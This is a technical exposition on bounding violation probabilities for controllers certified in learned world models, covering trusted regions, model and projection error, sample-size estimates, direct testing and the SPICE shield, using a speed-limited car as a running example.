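Earlier theorems often need the real-world exit probability. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), for example, subtracts the real-world probability of escaping to an unknown state from a policy's value. The term $\delta(c)$ in Suwandi's theorem is also a real-world probability, and Suwandi does not claim that a finite dataset is enough to estimate it. The coupling avoids the need for such a probability because the real and modelled runs are identical until they separate or leave $G$. An exit in the real run is therefore also an exit in the modelled run, unless the runs have already separated.

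*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses the same device, merging everything outside the modelled region into one state that it counts as unsafe. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead ends a run at an exit with a reward of zero, which is pessimistic only if the remaining rewards would not have been negative. In a safety calculation, ending the run without counting a violation would make the policy look safer the more often it left the region covered by the data.

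This method requires engineers to know $G$. In the example of the car whose engine responds more strongly above 0.85, suppose a policy accelerates at 0.8 from speed 0.9. If $G$ stops at 0.8, where the logs stop, every run leaves it immediately and the bound is 1, which is correct but vacuous. If an engineer instead extends $G$ to all speeds and assumes a model error of 0.0001, the model predicts no violation on the first step, and the bound for that step is 0.0001. But the true model error at this point is 0.8, and the car breaks the limit in 30 per cent of runs.

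### The car over 50 steps

Suppose a slow but exact program chooses the car's certified acceleration from a short list, and the car itself runs a neural network that imitates the program. In any state, the network's choice differs from the program's with probability at most 1 in 5,000, so $\varepsilon_p = 0.0002$. Inside $G$ the model error is at most $\varepsilon_m = 0.0001$. Over 50 steps in the model, 0.5 per cent of runs break the speed limit before leaving $G$, and 1 per cent leave $G$ first. (The next section explains how to estimate such numbers.) The bound is

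$$0.005 + 0.01 + 50 \times (0.0001 + 0.0002) = 0.03 .$$

Exits and projection error each contribute 0.01 to the bound, while modelled violations and model error each contribute 0.005. Counting only modelled violations would therefore give one sixth of the total bound.

The real probability of a violation could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.03. The same coupling also gives a lower limit, the modelled probability of a violation inside $G$ minus the error terms, but here it is negative. The real probability could nearly reach the upper limit: it would be 0.0297 if every exit, misprediction and wrong action caused a violation, and these events were independent of the violations and exits in the model.

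A model error of 0.0001 is hard to achieve for this car. With noise between −0.01 and 0.01 and accelerations up to 1, the estimated engine coefficient must be within 0.000002 of its true value, 0.1.

If the car drives for 500 steps and the two probabilities from the model stay at 0.005 and 0.01, the error terms reach $500 \times 0.0003 = 0.15$ and the bound rises to 0.165. The exact expression with powers only reduces 0.15 to 0.139. Keeping the error terms at 0.015 would require $\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_p$ to be ten times smaller. With the original errors, the simple bound becomes vacuous after about 3,300 steps.

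Holding the model's probabilities fixed understates the risk, because a longer drive gives the car more opportunities to speed or leave $G$. If the car had the same 1.5 per cent chance of doing either in every 50 steps, $q_{500}(G)$ would be 0.14 and the bound would be 0.29.

### Exits that cost less than a violation

Most exits probably do not end in a violation, so counting every exit as one can make the bound looser than necessary. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses a milder rule for AI agents that call software tools, some of which do irreversible things such as deleting a database. An engineer lists every possible outcome for each state and action. If the logs contain too few examples of a state and action, the calculation uses the most dangerous outcome on the list. The probability of an exit is then multiplied by the risk of a violation after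 that outcome. If this risk is at most 0.2 for the car, the exit term falls from 0.01 to 0.002 and the bound from 0.03 to 0.022.

The list must be complete because a missing outcome invalidates the guarantee, while extra outcomes only loosen it. In a test on a simulated file system, the logs contained no example of one hazard. A baseline that treated the estimated probabilities as exact wrongly certified the system as safe, while Baheri and Wei's certificate remained valid.

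Exits need not count toward the bound if the machine can check each action against $G$ before carrying it out and can always stop safely instead. The agents in Baheri and Wei's setting can hand control to a human instead of acting. With a safe stop, the car's bound would be 0.02. A vehicle in fast traffic may have no action that is safe in every state, in which case the stopping manoeuvre needs its own certificate.

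### How large to make the trusted region

Shrinking $G$ removes the pairs with the largest errors, which lowers $\varepsilon_m$, but more runs then leave $G$. The table gives invented but plausible numbers for three nested regions, with $\varepsilon_p = 0.0002$ throughout. The last column again holds $q$ fixed.

| Trusted region | $\varepsilon_m$ | $q_{50}(G)$ | Bound for 50 steps | Bound for 500 steps |
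|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.00001 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.145 |
| Medium | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.165 |
| Wide | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.606 |

The medium region gives the best bound for 50 steps and the narrow one for 500. Model error adds to the bound at every step, but a run can leave $G$ only once, so long horizons favour smaller regions. At the other extreme, Rabiei and colleagues effectively trust every state and action, so their bound needs no exit term, but it must use the largest mismatch over all states and actions.

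Each region gives a valid bound, so an engineer may use the smallest if the error limits for all the regions hold simultaneously. That condition also lets the engineer use the same data to choose a policy and certify it. For example, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves that if the estimated transition probabilities are accurate enough, the model's violation probabilities are close to the real ones for every policy in a class, including the one the algorithm picks.

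A region can also be too small for the machine to stay inside it. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) build a trusted region for machines without noise from balls of radius $r$ around training points. Let $e$ be the largest prediction error at those points, $b$ the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest training point, and $L$ a Lipschitz constant for the error. The prediction error is at most $Lb + e$ throughout the region. In a one-dimensional example, $L = 0.19$, $b = 0.36$ and $e = 0.12$, so the error is at most about 0.19.

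Their planner aims only for points at least this far inside the boundary, so the real machine stays in the region and the exit term is zero. This works only if the radius is larger than the error limit. Since $b$ cannot exceed $r$, any radius above $e/(1-L)$ is enough, or about 0.15 in the example if $L$ stays the same. When $L$ reaches 1, the errors can grow as fast as the region does, and the algorithm stops without a solution.

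Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show the same trade-off experimentally in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They train several predictors on the same data and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid, so the disagreement threshold sets the size of the trusted region. In one test, the training data contained only safe runs of a simulated car. With a calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and accepted 93 per cent of safe ones. It recognised only 43 per cent of unsafe states when the threshold was 0.3 higher, and accepted only 85 per cent of safe states when the threshold was 0.3 lower.

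Seo and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack, from 1,000 random starting positions. With a filter that ignored disagreement among the predictors, 30 per cent of attempts failed and 1 per cent were left unfinished. Treating disagreement as a failure reduced failures to 20 per cent but raised unfinished attempts to 8 per cent. They do not prove a bound on the failure rate, and they point out that predictions can be wrong even where the predictors agree.

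### When projection leads out of the data

A projection can make a policy safer in the model while taking it to states that the data barely cover. In the earlier example, the projection at speed 0.9 returns an acceleration of 0.9, which brings the car to a speed between 0.98 and 1.00. Suppose the logged drivers rarely went above 0.95 and $G$ ends there. The car then leaves $G$ on the next step in every run, so the bound is 1, even though the projection is exact and the model predicts no violation on the first step.

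Projecting onto actions that are safe and also keep the car in $G$ removes the exit term. The next speed must then satisfy $0.9 + 0.1a + 0.01 \le 0.95$, so the acceleration may be at most 0.4, which makes the car slower. Requiring both properties also makes it more likely that some state has no acceptable action.

Baheri and Wei avoid the projection error term. They assume that the controller always picks the most dangerous action the shield permits, so their certificate covers every controller behind that shield. An operator can replace one language model with another without a new certificate. For the car, this would remove the 0.01 that comes from the imperfect network, but $q_H(G)$ would have to cover the worst permitted driver instead of the certified policy. The change is worthwhile if it raises $q_{50}(G)$ by less than 0.01.

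### Multiplying instead of adding

*SPoRt* (2025) compares the two systems by ratios. Suppose that, from any state, no combination of action and next state is more than $\alpha$ times as likely with the deployed policy in the world as with the certified policy in the model. Then no event within $H$ steps is more than $\alpha^H$ times as likely. If the condition holds inside $G$, we can apply this to the event of violating the limit or leaving $G$:

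$$p_H(\hat\pi, P) \le \alpha^H q_H(G).$$

For $\alpha = 1.01$ and $H = 50$, the factor is 1.64, so the car's 0.015 becomes 0.025. The same condition allows a total variation distance of up to 0.0099 per step, which would give an additive bound of 0.51. The multiplicative bound is much tighter here because small differences in ratio can make an existing danger somewhat more likely but cannot create a new one.

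However, $\alpha$ is infinite if the world allows any transition that the model rules out, as with the pit in the earlier example. The factor also grows exponentially with the number of steps, reaching 145 over 500 steps, which makes the bound vacuous. *SPoRt* describes the bound as inherently conservative, since scaling up every probability makes the total exceed 1. The bound is tight only in the trivial case $\alpha = 1$.

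### What each step of the proof requires

The table lists the conditions the additive bound requires. If one of them fails, the calculated bound can be smaller than the true violation probability.

| Step | Condition | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start the runs together | Model and world have the same distribution over starting states | The bound lacks a term for the difference |
| Couple the actions | The policies differ by at most $\varepsilon_p$ in every state the runs reach together | $H\varepsilon_p$ is too small |
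| Check for an exit | $G$ contains no pair with an error above $\varepsilon_m$ | The exit term is too small |
| Couple the next states | The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the world still behaves as it did when engineers measured $\varepsilon_m$ | $H\varepsilon_m$ is too small |
| Compare the violations | Model and world agree on which states are unsafe | The modelled violation probability is too small |
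| Add the probabilities | $q_H(G)$ describes the certified policy over all $H$ steps | The violation and exit terms belong to a different policy or horizon |

Two of these conditions are easy to relax. If real and modelled journeys have different distributions of starting states, we add the total variation distance between those distributions to the bound once, as in the theorem of Kidambi and colleagues. If 3 per cent of real journeys start on ice and no modelled journeys do, the car's bound doubles from 0.03 to 0.06.

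The next state may also depend on history that the recorded state omits, such as how hot the brakes are. Baheri and Wei let $\eta$ be the largest change this history can cause in the next-state distribution, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their bound then grows by at most $H\eta/2$. For $\eta = 0.0004$ and $H = 50$ steps, the increase is at most 0.01.

As with the separate bounds, average errors are enough for the simpler form $H(\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_p)$, here averaged over modelled runs of $\pi^*$ up to their first exit. Janner and colleagues instead average the model error over the training data and add the distance $\varepsilon_\pi$ between the new policy and the behaviour policy. This distance appears twice in their bound because they first replace the new policy by the behaviour policy in the world, and then replace the behaviour policy by the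 new one while moving to the model. For violation probabilities, the same argument gives an error of $H(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)$ without any trusted region. If the car's policy departs from the logged drivers' behaviour in 1 per cent of its decisions, this error is more than 1 over 50 steps.

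## Estimating the terms from data

The calculation for the car assumed that four numbers were known: the modelled probabilities of a violation and of an exit, the projection error and the model error. The first three can be estimated in simulation once the trusted region is fixed. Estimating the model error requires data from the real car, often far more than testing the policy directly would.

### The violation probability in the model

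If the model has finitely many states, a computer can calculate the violation probability exactly. Let $u_j(s)$ be the probability that a modelled run in state $s$ is unsafe now or becomes so within $j$ steps. It is 1 in every unsafe state. In a safe state $u_0(s) = 0$ and, for a policy without randomness,

$$u_j(s) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, u_{j-1}(s').$$

Repeating this for $j = 1, \dots, H$ gives the violation probability from every starting state. Counting exits from the trusted region as violations gives $q_H(G)$. With a million states, 100 possible successors for each and 50 steps, the calculation takes 5 billion multiplications, which run in seconds.

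Continuous states require an approximation. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* groups states into boxes and computes, for each box and action, another box that contains every possible next state. A box counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. If a neural policy would choose different actions within a box, the calculation assumes the worst of them. The result is therefore an upper bound on the violation probability for every starting state in the box.

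Without noise, accelerating at 0.9 takes the car from speeds between 0.90 and 0.92 to speeds between 0.99 and 1.01, so the method counts the whole box as unsafe. If we split the box at 0.91, the lower half leads to speeds of at most 1.00 and is safe. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 intervals per variable, six variables give $10^{12}$ boxes. Bacci and Parker tested their method on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a pendulum. They assume that the physics is known and that randomness comes only from faults, such as a command that fails to execute.

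For larger models, engineers simulate runs, as in the first section. The accuracy then depends only on the number of runs. If a share $\hat q$ of $n$ independent runs violate the limit or leave $G$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$q_H(G) \le \hat q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Suppose 1,500 of 100,000 simulated runs are unsafe in this sense. With $\delta = 0.001$, the upper limit is 0.0209. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. Its upper limit is 0.0162, the largest probability $q$ of an unsafe run for which the chance of seeing 1,500 or fewer unsafe runs is at least $\delta$.

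Budde and colleagues also found that many simulation tools use intervals that miss the true probability more often than their stated confidence level allows. The textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, has zero width if no simulated run is unsafe, so 100 safe runs would seem to show that the probability of an unsafe run is exactly 0. Another mistake is to stop simulating once the interval is narrow enough, because its width depends on the same random results as the estimate. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this.

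### Model error in a finite state space

To estimate the transition probabilities for one state and action, we record $n$ next states and use their observed frequencies. Weissman and colleagues published the standard inequality for the error of this estimate in 2003. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate it for a distribution over $k$ outcomes:

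$$\Pr\big(\|\hat P - P\|_1 \ge x\big) \le (2^k - 2)\, e^{-nx^2/2}.$$

The distance $\|\hat P - P\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. The $k$ outcomes form $2^k$ events, and the factor $2^k - 2$ is the number of these whose estimated probability can be wrong, since the empty event always has probability 0 and the full set of outcomes always has probability 1. The result follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each event and adding up the failure probabilities.

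Setting $x = 2\varepsilon_m$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\big((2^k-2)/\delta\big)}{2\varepsilon_m^2} .$$

For the car's model error of $\varepsilon_m = 0.0001$ and a failure chance of $\delta = 0.001$, a state-action pair with two possible successors needs 380 million recorded transitions. With 100 successors, it needs 3.8 billion. Accuracy matters much more than the number of successors, because halving $\varepsilon_m$ quadruples the transitions needed, while a fiftyfold increase in successors raises them only tenfold.

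These figures are for a single state-action pair. To make the bounds hold for all pairs at once, *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) divides the allowed failure probability among them. For 10,000 pairs with two possible successor states each, the requirement rises to 840 million transitions per pair, or 8.4 trillion in total.

The inequality assumes independent samples, but steps from the same run can depend on one another. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) therefore replaces it with a bound for dependent sequences. A simpler argument works if the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) treats the next states for each state-action pair as an endless list drawn in advance, with each visit revealing the next entry. The policy can influence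 how many entries are revealed, but not what they are. If the inequality is made to hold for every possible number of visits, it therefore covers data collected by a policy that keeps changing.

### Needing fewer transitions

The worst-case figures leave room for improvement. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* limits the KL divergence instead of the total variation distance. For two outcomes, Mardia and colleagues give the inequality

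$$\Pr\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat P \,\|\, P) \ge x\big) \le 2e^{-nx},$$

so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the divergence is at most $\ln(2/\delta)/n$. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* combines such limits over a run with a single use of Pinsker's inequality, as Suwandi does. The model's contribution to the error in the violation probability is then at most

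$$\sqrt{\frac{H \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The car's bound allowed 0.005 for model error over 50 steps. Meeting that limit takes 7.6 million transitions per pair, a fiftieth of the earlier number. In general, the requirement grows with $H$ instead of $H^2$.

Estimating the probability of a rare outcome can take much less data. The figure of 380 million covers the hardest case, in which two possible next states are almost equally likely. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower than Hoeffding's for probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, if one of two successors never appears in 76,000 transitions, its probability is at most 0.0001 with 99.9 per cent confidence.

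Transition probabilities do not need to be estimated in a state where every action leads only to states from which no violation is possible, because they do not affect the result. By combining such shortcuts with better intervals, Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples in their experiments by a factor of up to 100. Their setting allows sampling from any state, including unsafe ones, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a road.

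### Why log loss is not enough for a neural model

Neural world models usually output continuous states or images, so no exact next state occurs often enough to estimate its probability by counting. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer point out that when the number of possible outcomes is unlimited, no bound on the total variation error can hold for every distribution at a given sample size. At best, engineers can compute a bound from the sample.

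Developers usually evaluate such a model by its log loss on held-out data, meaning recorded transitions that they did not use for training. The log loss is the average of $-\ln \hat P(s' \mid s,a)$. For a given state and action, its expected value splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big] = \mathcal{H}(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat P).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(P)$ measures the randomness of the world itself. A safety bound needs only the divergence, but the test measures the sum.

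Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two possible next states, whatever the current state. Its log loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ whichever one occurs, so log loss alone does not determine the model error. If the two states really are equally likely from every current state, the divergence and the model error are both 0. If the current state completely determines the next one, the divergence is 0.693 and the model error is 0.5.

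If engineers could estimate the entropy reliably, they could solve the problem by subtracting it from the log loss. Cohen, Kontorovich and colleagues note in *Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* that no estimator can guarantee accuracy without some prior assumption about the distribution. The physics of the system may justify such an assumption, for example if the only randomness comes from a sensor with known noise. Log loss is still useful for comparing two models on the same data, because the entropy cancels out.

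For discrete states, the entropy cannot be negative, so the expected log loss is an upper bound on the divergence. This bound is useful only if the world is almost free of randomness. Keeping the model's contribution to 0.005 over 50 steps requires an average divergence of at most 0.000001, and the bound can establish this only if the expected log loss is also that low. Even if engineers knew the entropy exactly, they would need 250 billion independent transitions to estimate the loss with a standard error of 0.000001, assuming individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5.

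Held-out data also come from the behaviour policy, so for the cautious drivers a low loss alone reveals nothing about speeds above 0.8.

For a model that predicts a single next state, the tolerance from the second section is easier to test. Engineers choose a distance $e$ and count the misses, which are transitions where the real next state is farther than $e$ from the prediction. If they find none in 69,000 independent test transitions, they can be 99.9 per cent confident that the probability of a miss, averaged over the behaviour policy's data, is at most 0.0001. The certificate must then allow for every error up to $e$, and the deployed policy may encounter misses up to $\kappa$ times as often.

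### Coverage where data are missing

With finitely many states, engineers can avoid estimating the coverage ratio $\kappa$ by letting $G$ contain exactly the pairs with enough recorded transitions to meet the error limit. The exit probability then accounts for the pairs outside $G$. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield uses visit counts in a similar way.

Continuous states rarely repeat, so engineers have to estimate a ratio of densities. One common method is to train a classifier to distinguish logged state-action pairs from those the new policy visits in the model. If the training set contains equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a pair a 90 per cent probability of coming from the new policy, the estimated ratio is $0.9/0.1 = 9$.

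Such estimates are least reliable where data are scarce, which is where the ratio is largest. Suppose the new policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time in some region, and one of 10,000 independent logged samples lies there. The estimated ratio is 10, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is 195, because a region that the behaviour policy visits once in 195,000 samples would still have a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the log. If no logged sample lies in the region, the ratio has no finite upper limit. A classifier still returns a finite number there, because it extrapolates from other regions. The new policy's share of time there also has to be estimated from the world model, which may be wrong in the same places.

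The Good–Turing estimate is a different statistic that measures how much a sample has missed. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, describe it for words in a text and derive a confidence interval for it. The share of the sample made up of words that occur exactly once is a nearly unbiased estimate of the probability that the next word will be new. If 120 of 10,000 independently logged situations occur exactly once, the behaviour policy has about a 1.2 per cent chance of meeting an unrecorded situation next. The estimate applies only to the policy that produced the log, and converting it to the new policy would mean multiplying it by $\kappa$, which is unknown.

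The coverage ratio is hard to avoid. In *LexiSafe* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, for example, the bound on excess safety cost depends on such a ratio unless the learned safe policy is identical to the behaviour policy.

### Projection error on simulated runs

Engineers can measure the projection error without driving the car, because the certified policy and its imitation are both programs. They simulate runs of the certified policy and check in each state whether the network would choose the same action. If 688 simulated runs of 50 steps contain no disagreement, engineers can be 99.9 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of runs contain one. This matches the 0.01 that projection error contributed to the car's bound. The check requires 34,400 exact projections, which take less than ten hours at one second each.

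Counting whole runs matters because successive states resemble each other. A network that is wrong in one unusual situation may be wrong for 20 steps in a row, so 34,400 states from 688 runs are not 34,400 independent tests. If the policies are random, engineers can compute the total variation distance between their action probabilities in every simulated state, add up the distances within each run, and average these sums over runs.

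For policies without randomness, one set of simulated runs can cover every term except model error. Engineers stop each simulated run at the first violation, exit or disagreement and count it as unsafe. In the coupling proof, the real run can contain a violation only if the simulated run is unsafe or a misprediction makes the two runs diverge. The share of unsafe runs is at most the sum of the three separate terms, and smaller if some runs have more than one of these problems.

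Each estimate has a chance of failing, and these chances add up. If the model-error limit and the simulation each fail with probability 0.001, the bound holds with 99.8 per cent confidence.

### Testing the real machine

An alternative is to run the deployed policy on the real car and count violations. If each run has violation probability $q$, then $n$ independent runs are all safe with probability $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.03$ and $n = 99$, this is 4.9 per cent. Ninety-nine runs without a violation therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the violation probability is at most 3 per cent.

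Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the general formula. With $k$ violations in $n$ runs, the upper limit is

$$\bar q = \max\big\{q : \Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ violations in } n \text{ runs}) \ge \delta\big\},$$

where the probability is the binomial one for violation probability $q$. This is the Clopper–Pearson limit again. Without violations it equals $1-\delta^{1/n}$, or 2.98 per cent for 99 runs. A single violation raises it to 4.7 per cent.

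The formula does not depend on the number of states or the length of a run, and it applies to any policy. It requires only that the runs be independent and take place under the same conditions as deployment. The runs can be physical or simulated, and the simulator can be a learned one. For simulated runs, Vincent and colleagues add an allowance $\alpha$ for the largest amount by which the real violation probability can exceed the simulated one. They suggest choosing $\alpha$ from experience or by comparing simulated and real runs. Another option is to set $\alpha$ to the sum of the terms for exits, model error and projection error in the previous section's bound.

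They tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot whose body had to stay between two heights in at least 70 per cent of runs. They repeated a ten-run test 1,000 times for each of 20 policies, allowing a 20 per cent chance of accepting an unsafe policy. The observed rate of false acceptance stayed below 20 per cent. In another experiment, they changed the spread of the robot's starting states after computing the limits. The limits still held with the stated confidence as long as the change raised the failure probability by no more than $\alpha$.

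Direct testing takes far less data than estimating the model error. Certifying the car's bound of 3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 227 runs of 50 steps without a failure, or 11,350 transitions. The model-based bound requires 7.6 million transitions for a single state and action, even with the more efficient KL argument.

However, each of those runs exposes the car and its surroundings to an untested policy. A good policy can also fail the test. If its true violation probability is 1 per cent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 99 runs without a violation.

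Choosing among several tested policies weakens the guarantee. Vincent and colleagues consider 100 identical policies, each with its own test. The policy with the lowest limit is simply the one with the luckiest test. If each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, the chosen one may have only a $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 per cent, chance of holding. To restore 95 per cent confidence for $m$ policies, each test must allow a chance of only $1-0.95^{1/m}$ that its limit is wrong. For 100 policies and a limit of 3 per cent, this requires 249 clean runs per policy instead of 99, or 24,900 in total. Choosing a policy by other means and testing only that one on new runs takes fewer runs.

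### How much data any method needs

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* also proves a lower limit on the data required to learn a safe policy. The learner may sample any state and action as often as it likes. It must return a policy whose violation probability is at most $\delta$, where some policy is known to stay below this limit by a margin $\rho$. In the worst case, succeeding with probability at least 2/3 requires a number of samples of at least

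$$c\,\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\rho^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon and $c$ is an unspecified constant.

In the proof, each state has one hidden safe action. At every step, the safe action leads to failure with probability about $1/(4H)$, where $H$ is the effective horizon, and the other actions have a slightly higher failure probability, by an amount proportional to $\rho/H$. A policy that meets the limit must choose the safe action most of the time in nearly every state, so finding one means identifying almost all the safe actions. One sample gives information of order $\rho^2/H$ about whether an action is the safe one, so each state-action pair needs about $H/\rho^2$ samples. With 10,000 pairs, an effective horizon of 100 and a margin $\rho$ of 0.001, the total is of order $10^{12}$ samples, ignoring the constant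 factor.

The paper's algorithm matches this limit up to logarithmic factors when each state and action has only a few possible successors. It also assumes a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which is computationally hard in general. If the policy must also come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, both the lower limit and the algorithm's requirement gain a term proportional to $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$.

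This second term has the same form as for learning without a safety constraint, so limiting the violation probability need not greatly increase the data needed to learn a good policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows a similar result for expected cost. If the cost may exceed its budget by up to $\varepsilon$, a number of episodes proportional to $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors, which matches unconstrained learning. Forbidding any excess raises this to $|S||A|H^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ measures how much room the budget leaves.

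### What the extra data buy

The same transition data can provide safety bounds for every policy at once. For each state and action, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* forms the set of all next-state distributions compatible with the data. It then computes the violation probability backwards from the last step, as in the exact calculation, but always uses the distribution in the set that makes this probability highest. If the sets contain the true distributions, the result is an upper bound on the violation probability for every policy, so there is no need to correct for the number of policies.

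Suppose a machine has ten states, ten actions and two possible successors for each state-action pair. Keeping the model's contribution to the bound within 0.005 over 50 steps for all 100 pairs takes about 1.2 billion transitions. Directly testing 40,000 policies, with a correction for the number tested, would take about as many. But the model-based certificate covers all 10 billion policies that always choose the same action in a given state.

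Looser limits need less data. In an experiment with a battery in a simulated electricity network, the algorithm had to keep the probability of excessive overload at or below 15 per cent. With 1,500 samples per state and action, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best safe policy in all 60. A comparison method that enforced the same limit indirectly, by capping expected cost, returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer.

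The model-based route can also be used to certify a policy before it controls the real machine, but this advantage depends on where the data come from. The algorithm in the battery experiment samples every state and action, including dangerous ones. On a real car, this would require the unsafe trials that the certificate was supposed to avoid. Using logs from a cautious behaviour policy adds no danger, but it restricts the certificate to policies that mostly stay within the logged states and actions.

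Engineers can combine the two routes by choosing a policy in the model and then testing it on the real machine. A model-based bound that is too weak for a final certificate can still bound the risk of the test. If the violation probability is bounded at 5 per cent per run, engineers can expect at most about five violations in 99 runs and decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

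## Shields that check actions against a learned model

Before each action a running machine takes, a shield checks whether a learned world model predicts a safe continuation, and replaces the action if it doesn't. An exact check removes violations that the model predicts, but risk remains from errors in the model and from states where no safe action exists. SPICE, the 2022 method of Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, computes the check symbolically. Two later methods, AMBS and RECREG, estimate the probability of a violation.

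### How SPICE finds the nearest safe action

SPICE follows the cycle described in the first section. It collects data, fits a model and trains the policy inside that model. In the first round it has no model, so it runs a random policy without a shield.

The learned model $M$ may be too complicated for exact reasoning, so the shield replaces it near the current state $x_0$ and the proposed action $u_0^*$ with a linear approximation:

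$$x' = Ax + Bu + c + \Delta, \qquad -\varepsilon \le \Delta_j \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for each component } j.$$

The unknown vector $\Delta$ lies in a box that allows for the approximation error. The shield must find actions that are safe for every $\Delta$ in the box.

To do this, SPICE computes a weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given property of its output. Edsger Dijkstra developed the idea for computer programs. For example, if a program adds 1 to a number and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is that the number exceeds −1. In SPICE, the "program" is the linear model, and the property is that all states within the look-ahead are safe.

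For the car at speed 0.9 with a look-ahead of two steps, the requirement is $v_1 \le 1$ and $v_2 \le 1$. The shield works backwards. It first replaces $v_2$ with $v_1 + 0.1a_1$ plus the worst possible noise, 0.01, and then replaces $v_1$ with $0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.01$. Only the two accelerations remain:

$$0.91 + 0.1a_0 \le 1, \qquad 0.92 + 0.1(a_0 + a_1) \le 1 .$$

Because the model is linear, each substitution produces another linear inequality. The shield can therefore find the nearest safe action with a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

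$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}} \|u_0 - u_0^*\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequalities above.}$$

Only the first action appears in the objective. The shield computes the later actions only to check that a safe continuation exists, and it solves the problem again at the next step. For a proposed acceleration of 1, Anderson and colleagues give 0.8 as the shield's answer, but this is correct only if the car cannot brake. If it can brake, 0.9 is closer to the proposal and also safe, for example when followed by $a_1 = -0.1$.

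Many safe regions are not convex. Suppose a robot moving in a plane is safe wherever $x \ge 2$ or $y \le 1$. It could satisfy either condition at each step, which gives 32 combinations over five steps. SPICE instead requires the plan to satisfy the same condition throughout, so it solves only two quadratic programs. This rules out some safe plans but never admits an unsafe one. Since the shield replans at every step, the robot can still switch from one condition to the other where both hold.

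### What the safety theorem requires

Suppose the model's prediction is within a distance $e$ of the true next state except with probability at most $\delta_M$, at every state and action. Theorem 1 then says that after $i$ shielded steps, with $i$ no larger than the look-ahead, the state is safe with probability at least

$$(1-\delta_M)^i .$$

The proof also covers the earlier states, so the condition derived above, $\delta_M \le 1-(1-\delta)^{1/H}$, keeps the probability of any violation in $H$ steps to at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $H = 5$, the largest permitted $\delta_M$ is 0.0102, but the paper's incorrect formula gives 0.98. With that value, Theorem 1 would guarantee five safe steps with probability of about two in a billion.

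The theorem also requires a larger error box than the paper specifies. Anderson and colleagues choose the box so that it contains the prediction of $M$, which covers the error of the linear approximation but not the error of $M$ itself. For example, the car's model with $\hat b = 0.09$ is already linear, so the box can have zero width. The shield then checks only $0.9 + 0.09a_0 \le 1$ at the first step and permits an acceleration of 1, after which the real car breaks the limit half the time. Yet every prediction is within 0.02 of the true speed, so the theorem with $e = 0.02$ and $\delta_M = 0$ implies that there are no violations.

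Widening the box by $e$ on each side fixes this. The first condition becomes $0.9 + 0.09a_0 + 0.02 \le 1$, which limits the acceleration to 0.888 and keeps the real speed below 1. The box in the paper's own speed-limit example includes the noise, so the authors probably intended something like this.

Finally, the quadratic program must have a solution in every state where the shield needs one, including those the machine reaches because of the shield's own actions. The paper's main text omits this condition. Its appendix requires only that some sequence of actions would keep the program solvable, which is too weak because the shield may choose a different sequence.

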